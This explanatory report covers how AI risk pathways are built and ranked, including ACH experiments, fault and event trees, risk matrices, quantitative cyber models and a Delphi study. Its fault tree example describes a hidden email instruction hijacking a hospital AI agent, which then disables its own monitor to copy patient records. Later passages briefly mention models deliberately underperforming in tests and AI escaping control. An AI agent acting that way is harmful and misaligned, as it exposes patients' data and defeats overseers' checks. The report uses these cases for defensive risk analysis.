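ACH did not clearly improve the ranking either. The average correlation between an analyst's ranking of the tribes and the correct one was 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without, where 1 would be a perfect match. Dhami, Belton and Mandel examined the written work of the same 50 people, so their paper is not an independent replication. In their analysis, 9 of 25 analysts with ACH picked the right tribe as most likely, compared with 8 of 24 without it. About six in each group would have done so by guessing.

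The population shares would have been a better guide than most of the analysts' reasoning. Ignoring all 12 features and copying the shares would have given an average error of just under 0.10, less than half that of either group. It would also have ranked the tribes correctly except for swapping the top two, a correlation of 0.8. Only 3 of the 25 analysts with ACH used the shares at all, compared with 13 of the 25 without it. ACH has no step for using base rates, and the training may have drawn attention away from them.

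ACH did make analysts much better at judging which features were most useful for telling the tribes apart. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. This did not improve their probability estimates, which fits the technique's crude way of combining the evidence.

### Consistency

In the tribe experiment, the fixed procedure of ACH apparently made analysts less consistent. Only 1 of the 25 analysts with ACH applied the scoring scale in the same way to every item of evidence, compared with 4 of the 9 untrained analysts whose scoring could be checked. The final conclusion matched the analyst's own revised matrix in 16 of 25 cases with ACH, while among untrained analysts it matched the earlier working in all 16 cases that allowed a comparison. These comparisons probably make the untrained group look more consistent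 than it was, because they leave out people who wrote down too little to check.

Karvetski and Mandel found a smaller difference in a larger sample. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked them whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Unlike the tribe experiment, this one used uncertain evidence, such as a background-check finding described as "likely" and informants with different reliability ratings. The cases came in pairs that were identical except that the two labels were swapped, so a consistent person would give mirror-image answers. The average discrepancy was 0.22 with ACH and 0.18 without it, a borderline statistically significant difference.

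In the same experiment, participants' ratings in the matrix were influenced by evidence they considered uninformative. Before seeing the cases, they had said how reliable they thought each kind of evidence was. Evidence they considered no better than a coin toss should have had no effect, but it moved their ratings about a third as far as evidence they considered certain. For example, an informant's claim that the suspect was a street artist seems to have affected the ratings even when participants thought the informant was no more reliable than chance.

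### The audit trail

ACH does better as a way to record reasoning. In the tribe experiment, all 25 analysts who used it drew a matrix, and 15 checked how far their conclusion depended on particular assumptions. Sixteen of the untrained analysts drew a matrix of some kind without being told to, but only one made such a check. A supervisor would have had more to examine in the ACH group's work, although in 9 of the 25 cases the stated conclusion did not follow from the matrix.

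Artner and colleagues found a similar mixture in real intelligence papers. In 2014 interviews, they found that none of the agencies they covered routinely measured how often analysts used structured techniques or how this affected quality. They then ran a small pilot review, in which only six of 29 CIA assessments published over two weeks clearly used a structured technique. Across the whole sample, papers that used one considered a wider range of outcomes and were clearer about their assumptions, whereas the others often assumed that current trends would continue. But most of the papers with alternative scenarios did not explain where the scenarios came from.

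The review did not examine whether the papers' conclusions proved correct. Analysts also chose whether to use a technique, so those who used one may already have been more open to alternatives. One reader is also too few to judge such papers reliably. According to the editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Marcoci and colleagues found that assessing an intelligence product takes at least three raters.

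### Two statistical repairs

Mandel and colleagues also tested two ways of correcting analysts' probabilities after the analysts had finished. Both reduced error substantially, but the size of the improvement is partly misleading.

Coherence adjustment changes one person's probabilities so that they obey the rules of probability. The man in the experiment belonged to exactly one of four tribes, so the probabilities analysts gave for the tribes should have added up to 1. On average they added up to 1.77 with ACH and 1.54 without it. Yet the probabilities they gave that he was from a friendly tribe and that he was from a hostile one added up to roughly 1, even though each category just combined two of the tribes. People tend to assign more total probability to a possibility once it is divided into parts, which psychologists call the unpacking effect.

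The simplest adjustment is to divide each probability by their sum. Suppose that an analyst gives three exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. These add up to 1.4, and dividing by 1.4 gives:

0.6 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.43

0.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.36

0.3 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.21

The adjusted figures add up to 1. Mandel and colleagues mainly used another version, which finds the closest set of probabilities that obeys the rules. In this example, it would subtract about 0.13 from each figure, leaving 0.47, 0.37 and 0.17 after rounding.

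Their adjustment cut the analysts' average error from 0.23 to 0.15, and simple division would have cut it to 0.13. It also removed nearly all of the difference between the two groups, so the ACH group's extra error came mostly from probabilities that were too high overall. Someone who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have had an error of about 0.135, so the adjustment brought the typical analyst only roughly level with that person. The adjustment also doesn't change the order in which an individual ranks the hypotheses, so the one at 0.6 still comes first and the one at 0.3 still comes last.

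The other correction is to average several people's estimates. When Mandel and colleagues averaged the adjusted probabilities of all 50 analysts, the error fell to 0.09, 61% below the original figure. Most of the gain came from averaging the first two or three people's estimates. Again, some of this would have happened anyway, because averaging random numbers pulled every tribe's probability towards 25%, which reduced the error by a similar amount.

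The better evidence for averaging is that the average ranking of the tribes came steadily closer to the correct one as it included more analysts, while averages of random numbers did not improve. The analysts evidently knew something about the order that was hard to see in any one person's answers. They never spoke to one another and, unlike experts in a Delphi study, never saw each other's estimates.

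In an experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, people judged three hypotheses before and after using ACH. Their averaged answers were more accurate before they used it, and this advantage grew with group size. One possible reason is that ACH led many of them to make the same mistake, since averaging can only cancel errors that differ from person to person.

Some kinds of training also have better results than ACH. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) describes a course of less than an hour that taught volunteers to avoid common forecasting errors. Over four years of forecasting tournaments, it improved accuracy by 6% to 11% compared with no training, as measured by Brier scores, which are based on the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (2015), Mandel gave 43 analysts brief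 lessons in laying out probability problems. Their answers were more consistent with the rules of probability afterwards, though he tested them immediately and had no untrained group for comparison.

### The dispute over validity

Wilcox and Mandel (2024), in *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique*, reviewed seven articles on six experiments. They concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve the quality of judgement and may harm it, although some parts of it might help, and they advised agencies not to make it compulsory. Mandel is also an author of several of the experiments on ACH, so the review is not fully independent. But Whitesmith's study and the one with law students, both by other researchers, also found no benefit.

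A central criticism of ACH is that it has no clear rule for weighing evidence. Mandel and colleagues give an example in which three analysts agree about the evidence but rank two explanations differently, only because they disagree about when to use a double minus. All three think five items count mildly against explanation A and three count more heavily against B, and all give A five single minuses. The first analyst uses double minuses freely and gives B three, so B has six points against it and A ranks first. The second saves double minuses for overwhelming evidence and gives B three single ones, so B ranks first. The third gives B two doubles and a single, so the explanations tie.

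The result also depends on which items the analyst lists, since ACH gives no guidance on how to divide up the evidence. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin included two features that always occurred together, so the second added no information. People using ACH tended to score them as separate pieces of evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Another criticism is that ACH neglects base rates, and the tribe experiment showed how much this can harm judgement.

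In the tribe experiment, only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed Heuer's instruction to judge the hypotheses by the evidence against them, and 19 added up the supporting evidence as well. Defenders of ACH can fairly object that the experiments did not test the method as Heuer wrote it, and so do not show that the procedure itself failed. The objection is less useful to an agency, which has to work with whatever its analysts do after training. Following the instruction might not have helped anyway, because supporting evidence contains information too.

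Another defence is that real analysts work in teams, while most experiments test people alone. Teams using these techniques have hardly been studied. Convertino and colleagues had nine groups of three students use a shared version of ACH, and found confirmation bias in every group, especially where the members began with similar beliefs. They had no groups without ACH for comparison, so they could not tell whether it had reduced or increased the bias.

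Laboratory problems also leave out deception. The man in the tribe experiment had taken a truth serum, so the analysts had no reason to doubt what he said. Mandel and colleagues answer that if ACH does not help with an easy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a hard one. The graffiti experiment supports them to some extent, because its informants were unreliable. But participants in both experiments were told all the possible explanations, so neither experiment could test whether ACH leads people to think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed, which may be its most valuable effect.

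Heuer and Pherson argued that a technique has "face validity" if someone designed it to counter a known error in thinking and it appears to do so. A common version of this view in intelligence agencies is that an imperfect technique is better than nothing. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) say this is probably wrong and want agencies to test techniques in rigorous trials before relying on them. Results for other techniques support their caution. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments by Tetlock in which writing scenarios made predictions less accurate, and studies in which a devil's advocate sometimes left people more confident in the view they already preferred.

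### How far the evidence reaches AI pathways

These results apply most directly to explaining an AI incident after the event. They support using the matrix to find the important evidence and estimating the probabilities separately. Averaging the answers of three people who do this independently would also help.

We can learn much less from them about ranking future pathways. The researchers could measure accuracy in the tribe experiment because they had written the problem and could calculate the answer. Nobody can calculate the answer for the pathogen pathway, which also lacks the kind of base rate that would have helped the analysts most.

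The unpacking effect probably does apply to panels ranking AI pathways. In an earlier experiment by Mandel, students' probabilities for terrorism by al-Qaeda and for terrorism by anyone else added up, on average, to 2.4 times the probability they gave for terrorism as a whole. A panel that considers "cyberattacks" as five separate pathways may likewise assign them more probability in total than it would assign to the single category. Making the five probabilities add up to 1 would be a mistake, because more than one of the pathways could occur. But the panel's answers should still obey other rules of probability, such as the rule that a chain of events cannot be more probable than any one of its steps.

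Averaging may also help a panel on AI if its members know something relevant. It will help less where there is little evidence and they have all read the same few studies.

Researchers could check a panel's consistency without knowing the right answers, as Karvetski and Mandel did, by asking about the same pathway twice in different words. To measure accuracy, they could use past incidents whose causes engineers have established, like the truck failures at Volvo, or forecasts that can be checked within a year. Good results would be some reason to trust the panel on similar questions, but only weak evidence that its estimates for rare catastrophes are accurate. Consistency alone would be even weaker evidence, because someone who gave each tribe 25% would obey every rule of probability without having learned anything about the man.

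## How are possible pathways built and scored?

Analysts build a pathway by breaking a harm down into the events that have to happen before it. They then score the pathway by estimating how likely those events are and how much damage would follow. The main tools, fault trees and event trees, come from the nuclear and aerospace industries. *Open Problems*, by Jackson and colleagues, traces them to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. That study was the first to use them on a large scale to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. Unlike analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), these tools work for failures that could all happen in the same year.

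### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree works backwards from a harm. The analyst asks what could directly cause the harm, then what could cause each of those causes, and stops at events whose probabilities someone can estimate. Gates connect each event to its causes. An AND gate means that all the causes must happen to produce the event, and an OR gate means that any one is enough.

Suppose a hospital has an AI agent that sorts email and fetches documents for staff, and the harm is that criminals copy patient records. The criminals could send a fraudulent email that gets past the spam filter and persuades a clerk to type in a password, which would open one clinic's records. Or they could hide an instruction in an email that tells the agent to fetch the records for them. This second pathway works only if administrators have given the agent more access than it needs, the agent obeys the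 instruction, and the monitor that should block large transfers fails.

Each of these combinations is a minimal cut set, meaning that its failures are together enough to cause the harm, but not if any one of them is missing. A stolen password and a failed monitor would also be enough, but that combination isn't minimal, because criminals with a password don't need the monitor to fail. Cut sets are useful even without probabilities. The hospital can close a route by preventing any one failure in its set, and a set with only one failure means there is no second line of defence on that route.

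Suppose that in a given year the filter lets a fraudulent email through with probability 0.2, and that the clerk then falls for it with probability 0.1. The chance of both is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. For the agent route, the probabilities are 0.5 for excessive access, 0.3 for obeying the instruction and 0.05 for a failed monitor. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0075. Suppose also that a stolen password would cost the hospital $1 million, and that a hijacked agent, which exposes every patient's records, would cost $10 million. The password route is more than twice as likely, but its expected loss is $20,000 a year, compared with $75,000 for the agent route.

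An event tree starts with a first event and works forwards, splitting at each point where a barrier might hold or fail. If an email with a hidden instruction is certain to arrive each year, the possible outcomes are:

- The agent ignores it: 0.7
- The agent obeys but lacks the access: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15
- The agent obeys and has the access, but the monitor blocks the transfer: 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.1425
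- The criminals copy the records: 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0075

These add up to 1, and they include near misses, which the fault tree left out. For every theft, the hospital should expect 19 occasions when only the monitor prevented one. Staff can count these near misses before the hospital loses any records.

Analysts often use event trees and fault trees together, with an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree for the chance that each barrier fails. Both work best for equipment that either functions or doesn't. Touzet and colleagues sketch a fault tree for an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. One branch requires both convincing fakes and a failure of human oversight to detect them. OR gates connect this branch to precise targeting of persuadable voters and to amplification by a platform's algorithms. Taken literally, the OR gates mean that precise targeting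 would be sufficient even with no fakes to deliver. A more careful tree would have a similar problem, because no list of failures guarantees that an election will be destabilised. The analyst would have to estimate the probability that those failures destabilise the election, and that estimate would probably matter more than the rest of the tree.

### Failures that happen together

The calculation for the hijacked agent depends on the monitor being no more likely to fail when the other two failures have occurred, which may not be true. If the agent's excessive access includes the monitor's settings, criminals who control the agent can tell it to switch the monitor off. Suppose the monitor fails with probability 0.2 once the first two failures have occurred. The chance of all three is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03, and the agent route ranks first on both measures.

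| Route | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen password | 0.02 | $1 million | $20,000 |
| Hijacked agent, independent failures | 0.0075 | $10 million | $75,000 |
| Hijacked agent, linked failures | 0.03 | $10 million | $300,000 |

The monitor's overall failure rate could still be 5% if it failed in 20% of the cases where the criminals controlled an agent with wide access and in about 2.4% of the others. An analyst who took the 5% from maintenance records would then underestimate the route's likelihood by a factor of four, even though the overall rate was correct.

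AI pathways are especially prone to this because one model may help with every step. As Jackson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems*, a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Suppose that an attack has five steps and that there is an even chance the attackers' model is strong. A strong model completes each step with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.2. On average each step succeeds half the time, so an analyst who assumed independence would put the chance of completing all five at 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The correct figure is:

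0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.16

The chance is about five times the analyst's estimate. The estimate for a pathway with only one AI-assisted step would not change. Assuming independence therefore makes estimates too low and ranks long pathways in which AI helps throughout below short ones in which it helps once.

A similar problem arises when a model treats repeated attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed. Touzet and colleagues note that attackers learn from their first hundred failures, so the next attempt is more dangerous than the earlier ones. The model will therefore underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

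Analysts cannot realistically estimate the link between every pair of steps, because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five steps to 45 with ten. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume the steps are independent, although this is rarely justified. A practical compromise is to model only a few causes that many steps share, such as how capable the AI system is or how much it can access.

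### Why scores on a grid mislead

Many organisations score each pathway's likelihood and severity, usually from 1 to 5, instead of estimating probabilities. They then use a table called a risk matrix to convert the two scores into a priority, often by multiplying them. This method is quick, but it can rank the wrong pathway first.

Suppose that pathway A has a severity of 5 and a likelihood of 2, while pathway B has a severity of 3 and a likelihood of 4. The products are 10 and 12, so B ranks first. Now suppose that each step up the severity scale means ten times as much damage, with 3 standing for $1 million and 5 for $100 million, and that likelihoods of 2 and 4 stand for 1% and 10% a year. The expected losses are:

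A: 0.01 × $100 million = $1 million

B: 0.1 × $1 million = $100,000

A is ten times worse than B, although its score is lower. The scores only rank the levels, and multiplying them treats severity 5 as less than twice as bad as severity 3 when it is a hundred times as bad. When each step on a scale multiplies the underlying quantity by a fixed factor, adding the scores is correct. Here, two steps of likelihood multiply the risk by ten, as does one step of severity, so the right total is the severity score plus half the likelihood score, which is 6 for A and 5 for B.

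Renumbering the scale can also change the order of two pathways, even when nobody has learned anything new about either. If the organisation numbered its five levels of severity 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, A would score 16 × 2 = 32 and B would score 4 × 4 = 16. A change in order caused by a change in scale, assumption or method is called a rank reversal.

Louis Anthony Cox set out the standard critique in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, that it can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and that it can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Matrices do worst when frequent hazards are mild and severe ones are rare, and their ratings can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Many lists of AI failures fit this pattern, ranging from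 frequent, mild harms such as fraudulent emails to rare, severe ones such as a pathogen. A matrix also hides large differences in severity if its top category has no upper limit, since losses of $100 million and $100 billion would both score 5.

In one version of failure mode and effects analysis, which examines a system part by part, engineers multiply scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection to get a "risk priority number". The detection score adds information about whether anyone would notice the failure in time, but multiplying the scores has the same flaw.

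A grid does less harm if people use it only to display risks and don't multiply the scores. If officials also print the range of probabilities and losses beside each score, readers can check the ranking themselves. But once officials have agreed on those ranges, they have most of what they need to estimate the expected loss directly.

### From a scenario to an expected loss

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method that uses estimated quantities instead of scores to calculate the expected harm from each scenario, with and without AI. An overlapping team tried the method on cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), modelling nine kinds of attack, from amateurs sending phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states.

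The first step is to choose the scenarios. The team describes each attack by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack). Five levels of attacker, 16 sectors of critical infrastructure and seven vectors would give 560 combinations. The team removed unrealistic combinations, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence networks, and those where they expected AI to make little difference. They favoured attacks that were already common, merged near-duplicates and redefined some of the vectors with the help of cybersecurity experts. This selection is already a form of ranking, because it excluded some scenarios by expert judgement before anyone had calculated an expected loss.

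In the second step, the team breaks each scenario into four factors and multiplies them:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of the individual steps. For cyberattacks, the steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving through the network. An attack succeeds only if every tactic in the scenario succeeds, and the experts estimate the probability of each tactic assuming the one before it worked.

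Within a tactic, the team uses AND, OR and CHOICE gates. A CHOICE gate covers cases where attackers have several methods but can try only one. For example, they might take data out through a hidden network channel or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but trying one might expose them before they could try the other. If each method works 40% of the time, an attacker who can try both independently succeeds 64% of the time, compared with 40% for one who has to choose.

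The third step is to estimate the baseline, which is the loss if attackers gained no benefit from AI. For cyberattacks, analysts base this estimate mostly on incident reports and industry statistics, and a specialist then reviews it. To test the review, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities in one model, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and honest errors may be more plausible than planted ones. Some pathways, such as an AI system escaping human control, have no baseline because there is no earlier version of the harm without AI.

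The fourth step is to choose indicators of how capable an AI model is, and the fifth is to estimate how each factor would change as capability rises. The cyber study used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench uses puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software vulnerabilities. For each of several tasks, experts estimated the value a factor would take if attackers had a model that could do that task and all the easier ones. They gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in the range. Human experts did this for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. A language model playing the parts of five experts made the estimates for the other scenarios.

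The final step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation repeats the same procedure many times: it picks one expert, draws a random value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Using one expert for each round preserves any tendency of that expert to estimate high or low across all factors.

A small invented example shows how AI can change the result. Suppose that 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, that 5% succeed and that each success does $200,000 of damage. The expected loss is $10 million. If AI raises the number of groups by half, attempts and the chance of success by a fifth each, and damage by a tenth, the loss becomes:

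150 × 12 × 0.06 × $220,000 ≈ $23.8 million

No single factor rose by more than 50%, but the total more than doubled. A developer who measured only how much the model raised each attack's chance of success would have found a 20% increase.

The simulation by Murray and colleagues shows how unsure the experts are about the average annual loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. On its own, it therefore can't support claims such as an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage, although Murray and colleagues say their method can. Suppose everyone knew that an attack had a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The simulation would return $10 million every time, although a real year would bring either no loss or a loss of $1 billion. An official deciding how large a reserve to hold would need a further calculation of how losses vary from year to year.

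### What the nine scenarios showed

In seven of the nine scenarios, modeled expected harm was higher when attackers had the best AI of October 2025 than when they didn't. It rose further with a hypothetical AI that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks. Phishing by amateurs had the largest proportional increase at the 2025 level. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor.

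The study also paired some scenarios to see whether AI would help attackers move on to larger targets. For ransomware, successful attacks rose considerably against small businesses but only modestly against large ones. For infrastructure sabotage, more attackers turned to large facilities, but successful attacks on small ones grew faster.

In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large businesses and espionage by states, expected harm fell at the 2025 level. The language model's stated reason was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues found another reason that has nothing to do with attackers. The language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones in the baseline, and this lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as damage, they calculate the average as:

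(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

If the baseline range for damage runs from $0.5 million to $19.5 million and the most likely value is $1 million, the average is $4 million. If the estimate with AI keeps the same most likely value but ranges from $0.5 million to $1.5 million, the average is $1 million. The expected loss falls by three-quarters because the second range leaves out the worst cases. A drop this large could easily reverse the order of two scenarios.

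There are two other reasons to be careful with the order. The study had no benchmark for social engineering, the manipulation of people, so its benchmarks fit the scenario with the largest increase worst. A larger proportional increase also does not necessarily mean a larger increase in harm. If AI multiplies a $10 million loss by ten, it adds $90 million, while doubling a $1 billion loss adds $1 billion.

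The results also depend on whether the estimates come from human experts or a language model. For ransomware against small businesses, the only scenario with both kinds of estimate, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Errors in these quantities multiply, so if all three in the formula were 70% too low, the total would be less than 3% of the correct figure (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). The human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the language model's. This wouldn't affect the ranking if the language model were too low by the same factor in all nine scenarios, but the other eight have no human estimates to check against.

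Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions but think the results can be useful for setting priorities. They are clearly right about the exact numbers, but using the results to set priorities is more doubtful because the problem with the ranges affects the ranking as well as the amounts. The models are more useful for finding which steps and assumptions most affect the result, and for giving critics specific numbers to dispute.

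The method also can't rank everything on the official's list. Murray and colleagues think it would work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but so far they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They don't claim it works for bias, so the ranking would leave out the system that wrongly refuses welfare payments.

### Networks that share a cause

Bayesian networks can represent the links between failures. A network is a diagram in which each circle stands for something uncertain, and an arrow from one circle to another means that the first affects the probability of the second. Each circle has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the circles that point to it. In the five-step attack example, the strength of the attackers' model would have its own circle, with arrows to all five steps, and the network would give the correct 16%.

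Analysts can also use a network to reason from effects to causes. If they see the attackers complete the first step, the chance that the model is strong rises from 50% to 80%. The chance that the other four steps will all succeed then rises from 21% to 33%. If the steps were treated as independent, the first success would not change the estimate for the rest.

Murray and colleagues make limited use of Bayesian networks in their calculations. The success of each attack step depends on a benchmark score and on whether the previous step succeeded, which captures some of what the steps have in common. They acknowledge that the network can't use success in one tactic to estimate the chance of success in another. The network also has no arrow from the chance of success to the number of attackers, although more people would presumably try an attack that usually worked.

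*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader network for determining when an AI system's cyber risk becomes intolerable. In aviation, the US regulator sets a numerical limit, requiring failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers mostly describe capabilities instead. Google's threshold, for example, is a model that provides "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Two people could agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it meets this threshold.

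The proposal is to break such a concern down into measurable variables and update the network as evidence arrives. The phishing case study covers how realistic and personal the messages are, how far attackers have automated their infrastructure, how many messages they send, and how well AI-based defences work. The network described in *Open Problems* represents defences separately, whereas Murray and colleagues left new defences out of their first models.

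The arrows themselves can become outdated. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. Jackson and colleagues take this as a sign that complex attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. An analyst building a network in 2023 would probably have drawn a strong arrow from the attacker's skill to the attack's complexity. New data about skill would not have helped much if the table behind that arrow was wrong.

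The number of probabilities a network needs also grows quickly as causes are added. A yes-or-no event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. A standard network cannot contain a loop, so it can't directly represent attackers changing their methods, defenders responding and attackers changing again. Analysts can represent this cycle by repeating the network for each period, but each repetition needs more estimates.

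### Starting from the system

Murray and colleagues begin with a few chosen attacks, while Wisakanto and colleagues, in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), begin with the AI system. As Touzet and colleagues and *Open Problems* describe the method, assessors go through the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and the tools and access it has. For each one, they ask what harm could follow if the system performed very well or if it failed. They trace pathways forwards from the system to harms and backwards from harms to the system. This should make assessors less likely to overlook a pathway because nobody has seen it before. But the method produces a number of pathways that Murray and colleagues call "potentially overwhelming".

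The estimates are deliberately coarse. Assessors place each pathway in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands, and a table converts each pair of bands into one of ten risk levels. They can estimate likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm if it occurs. For example, hypothetical probabilities of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.01 give a likelihood of 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

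This table looks like a risk matrix, but each likelihood band has defined odds, and the bands step up by orders of magnitude. This removes much of the confusion about what a score means, but the table still loses detail. If a likelihood band and a severity band each cover a factor of ten, two pathways in the same cell can differ in expected harm by a factor of almost 100. The official should therefore treat pathways in the same cell as unranked and be cautious about ranking those in neighbouring cells.

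Which design is better depends partly on the question. Starting from the system is better for an official who wants to find unfamiliar pathways. An official who already has a shortlist of attacks and wants to know which step to defend needs the more detailed scenarios.

### How much detail helps

Estimating a separate probability for each of 14 tactics has some advantages over estimating three probabilities for a whole pathway. Experts find narrow questions easier to answer, tests can measure individual steps, and defenders can see where an attack is most likely to fail.

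However, every estimate adds error. Suppose that each estimate in a chain is wrong by a factor of two, as likely too high as too low. Some of the errors will cancel out, but a chain of three steps will still typically be wrong by a factor of about 3, and a chain of ten by a factor of about 9. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, so an expert who sets each of ten probabilities 20% too low ends up with about a tenth of the right answer. Splitting a pathway into more steps improves the result only if the narrower questions reduce the error in each estimate enough to offset this accumulation.

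Describing a pathway in more steps can also move it down the list for no good reason, because each extra step multiplies the result by another number below 1. Suppose experts think attackers have a 70% chance of getting into a network. Asked about three stages separately, they might give each one 80%, but the product is 51%. This is the reverse of the unpacking effect. When an official compares a pathway described in 12 steps with one described in four, the difference in scores may come from how the analysts chose to divide the pathways into steps.

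Another reason a detailed model can give too low an estimate is that it may leave out some routes. An expert asked whether a state could break into a network can draw on every method they have heard of, including ones they could not list, but an expert asked about three specified methods can consider only those three. Murray and colleagues note that engineers usually add a "leak" term for routes outside the model, and that they left it out for simplicity.

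Their rules for limiting the number of steps are sensible. They avoid splitting a step if data already exist on how often it succeeds overall, and they leave out steps that an attack could do without or whose failure another step already covers. The result may still look more exact than it is. *Open Problems* reports that participants in the expert workshop warned that when data are sparse, finer models can give a false sense of accuracy and depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions.

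An analyst can test whether a ranking depends on uncertain estimates by varying each estimate across its plausible range and checking whether the order changes. If a pathway stays first when its least certain step is made three times less likely, the uncertainty about that step doesn't matter for the ranking. If a small change reverses the order, reporting expected losses to the nearest dollar is of little use.

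### When several models agree

Jackson and colleagues report an emerging view among the workshop's participants that AI risk needs several models rather than a single best one. They argue that two models may give very different figures for annual damage and still rank three measures in the same order of value. The same reasoning applies to pathways. Suppose one model estimates the expected losses from three pathways at $40 million, $10 million and $2 million, and another estimates them at $400 million, $90 million and $30 million. The estimates differ by a factor of about ten, but an official who can prepare for only two pathways would choose the same two under either model.

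Agreement on the order of pathways is possible because some errors affect every pathway alike. If developers failed to bring out a model's full abilities in testing, or the model deliberately underperformed, every estimate based on its benchmark scores would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that including this possibility would matter more than any other single factor in their models. If it raised all the expected losses by a similar proportion, it would change the amounts enormously without changing the order. But it would probably raise losses more for the pathways that depend most on AI, so the order could change.

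An official deciding how much to spend, or whether a system has crossed a threshold, also needs to know the amount of risk, not just the order of the pathways. Jackson and colleagues suggest that setting a threshold may call for cautious upper estimates, while choosing between measures may need only a rough sense of which is better.

Agreement between models is stronger evidence when the models are more different. If both rely on the same benchmarks and the same few experts, the second adds little, for the same reason that three copies of a language model added little when they agreed about a truck's fault. A better comparison would use a scenario model, a Bayesian network and a coarse assessment that started from the system, each with its own experts. If their results differed, analysts could look for the assumption that caused the difference.

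Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Nobody can yet do this for catastrophic AI risks, because there are no outcomes to check the models against. The models can still be weighted equally, but a simple average can hide disagreement between them. Suppose three models estimate the expected losses from pathways A and B, in millions of dollars. The first gives 3 and 1, the second gives 4 and 2, and the third gives 20 and 100. A ranks first in two of the three models, but B ranks first on average, with a mean loss of about 34 compared with 9 for A.

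The official shouldn't settle this by going with the majority of the models. The third model may contain a mistake, or it may be the only one that allows for rare and very large losses. Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates these losses, and they recommend modelling them separately. If the other two models have the same weakness, their agreement about A mostly shows that both leave out the worst losses B could cause.

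## What have expert panels ranked highest, and how firm is the order?

In late 2025, 272 AI experts rated 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. Three risks tied for first place: dangerous AI capabilities, competition between AI developers or states, and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. The next two were so close behind that their exact positions mean little. The results support a rough grouping of the risks much better than an exact order.

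### How the Delphi study worked

Between the rounds of a Delphi study, experts see only an anonymous summary of one another's answers and reasons. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or famous member to sway the others, and repeating the questions lets people who misunderstood a definition correct their answers. A Delphi study doesn't have to aim for agreement. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed 29 European AI experts in two rounds, the first designed to find the issues on which they disagreed most.

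The MIT-led team took its 24 risks from an existing catalogue, whose compilers had sorted risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about, which came to about eight each on average. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of severity to show how much harm they expected by September 2030. Suppose that a panellist gives 10 points to negligible harm (level 1), 20 to minor (2), 30 to substantial (3), 25 to severe (4) and 15 to catastrophic (5). The mean severity is then:

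0.10 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.15

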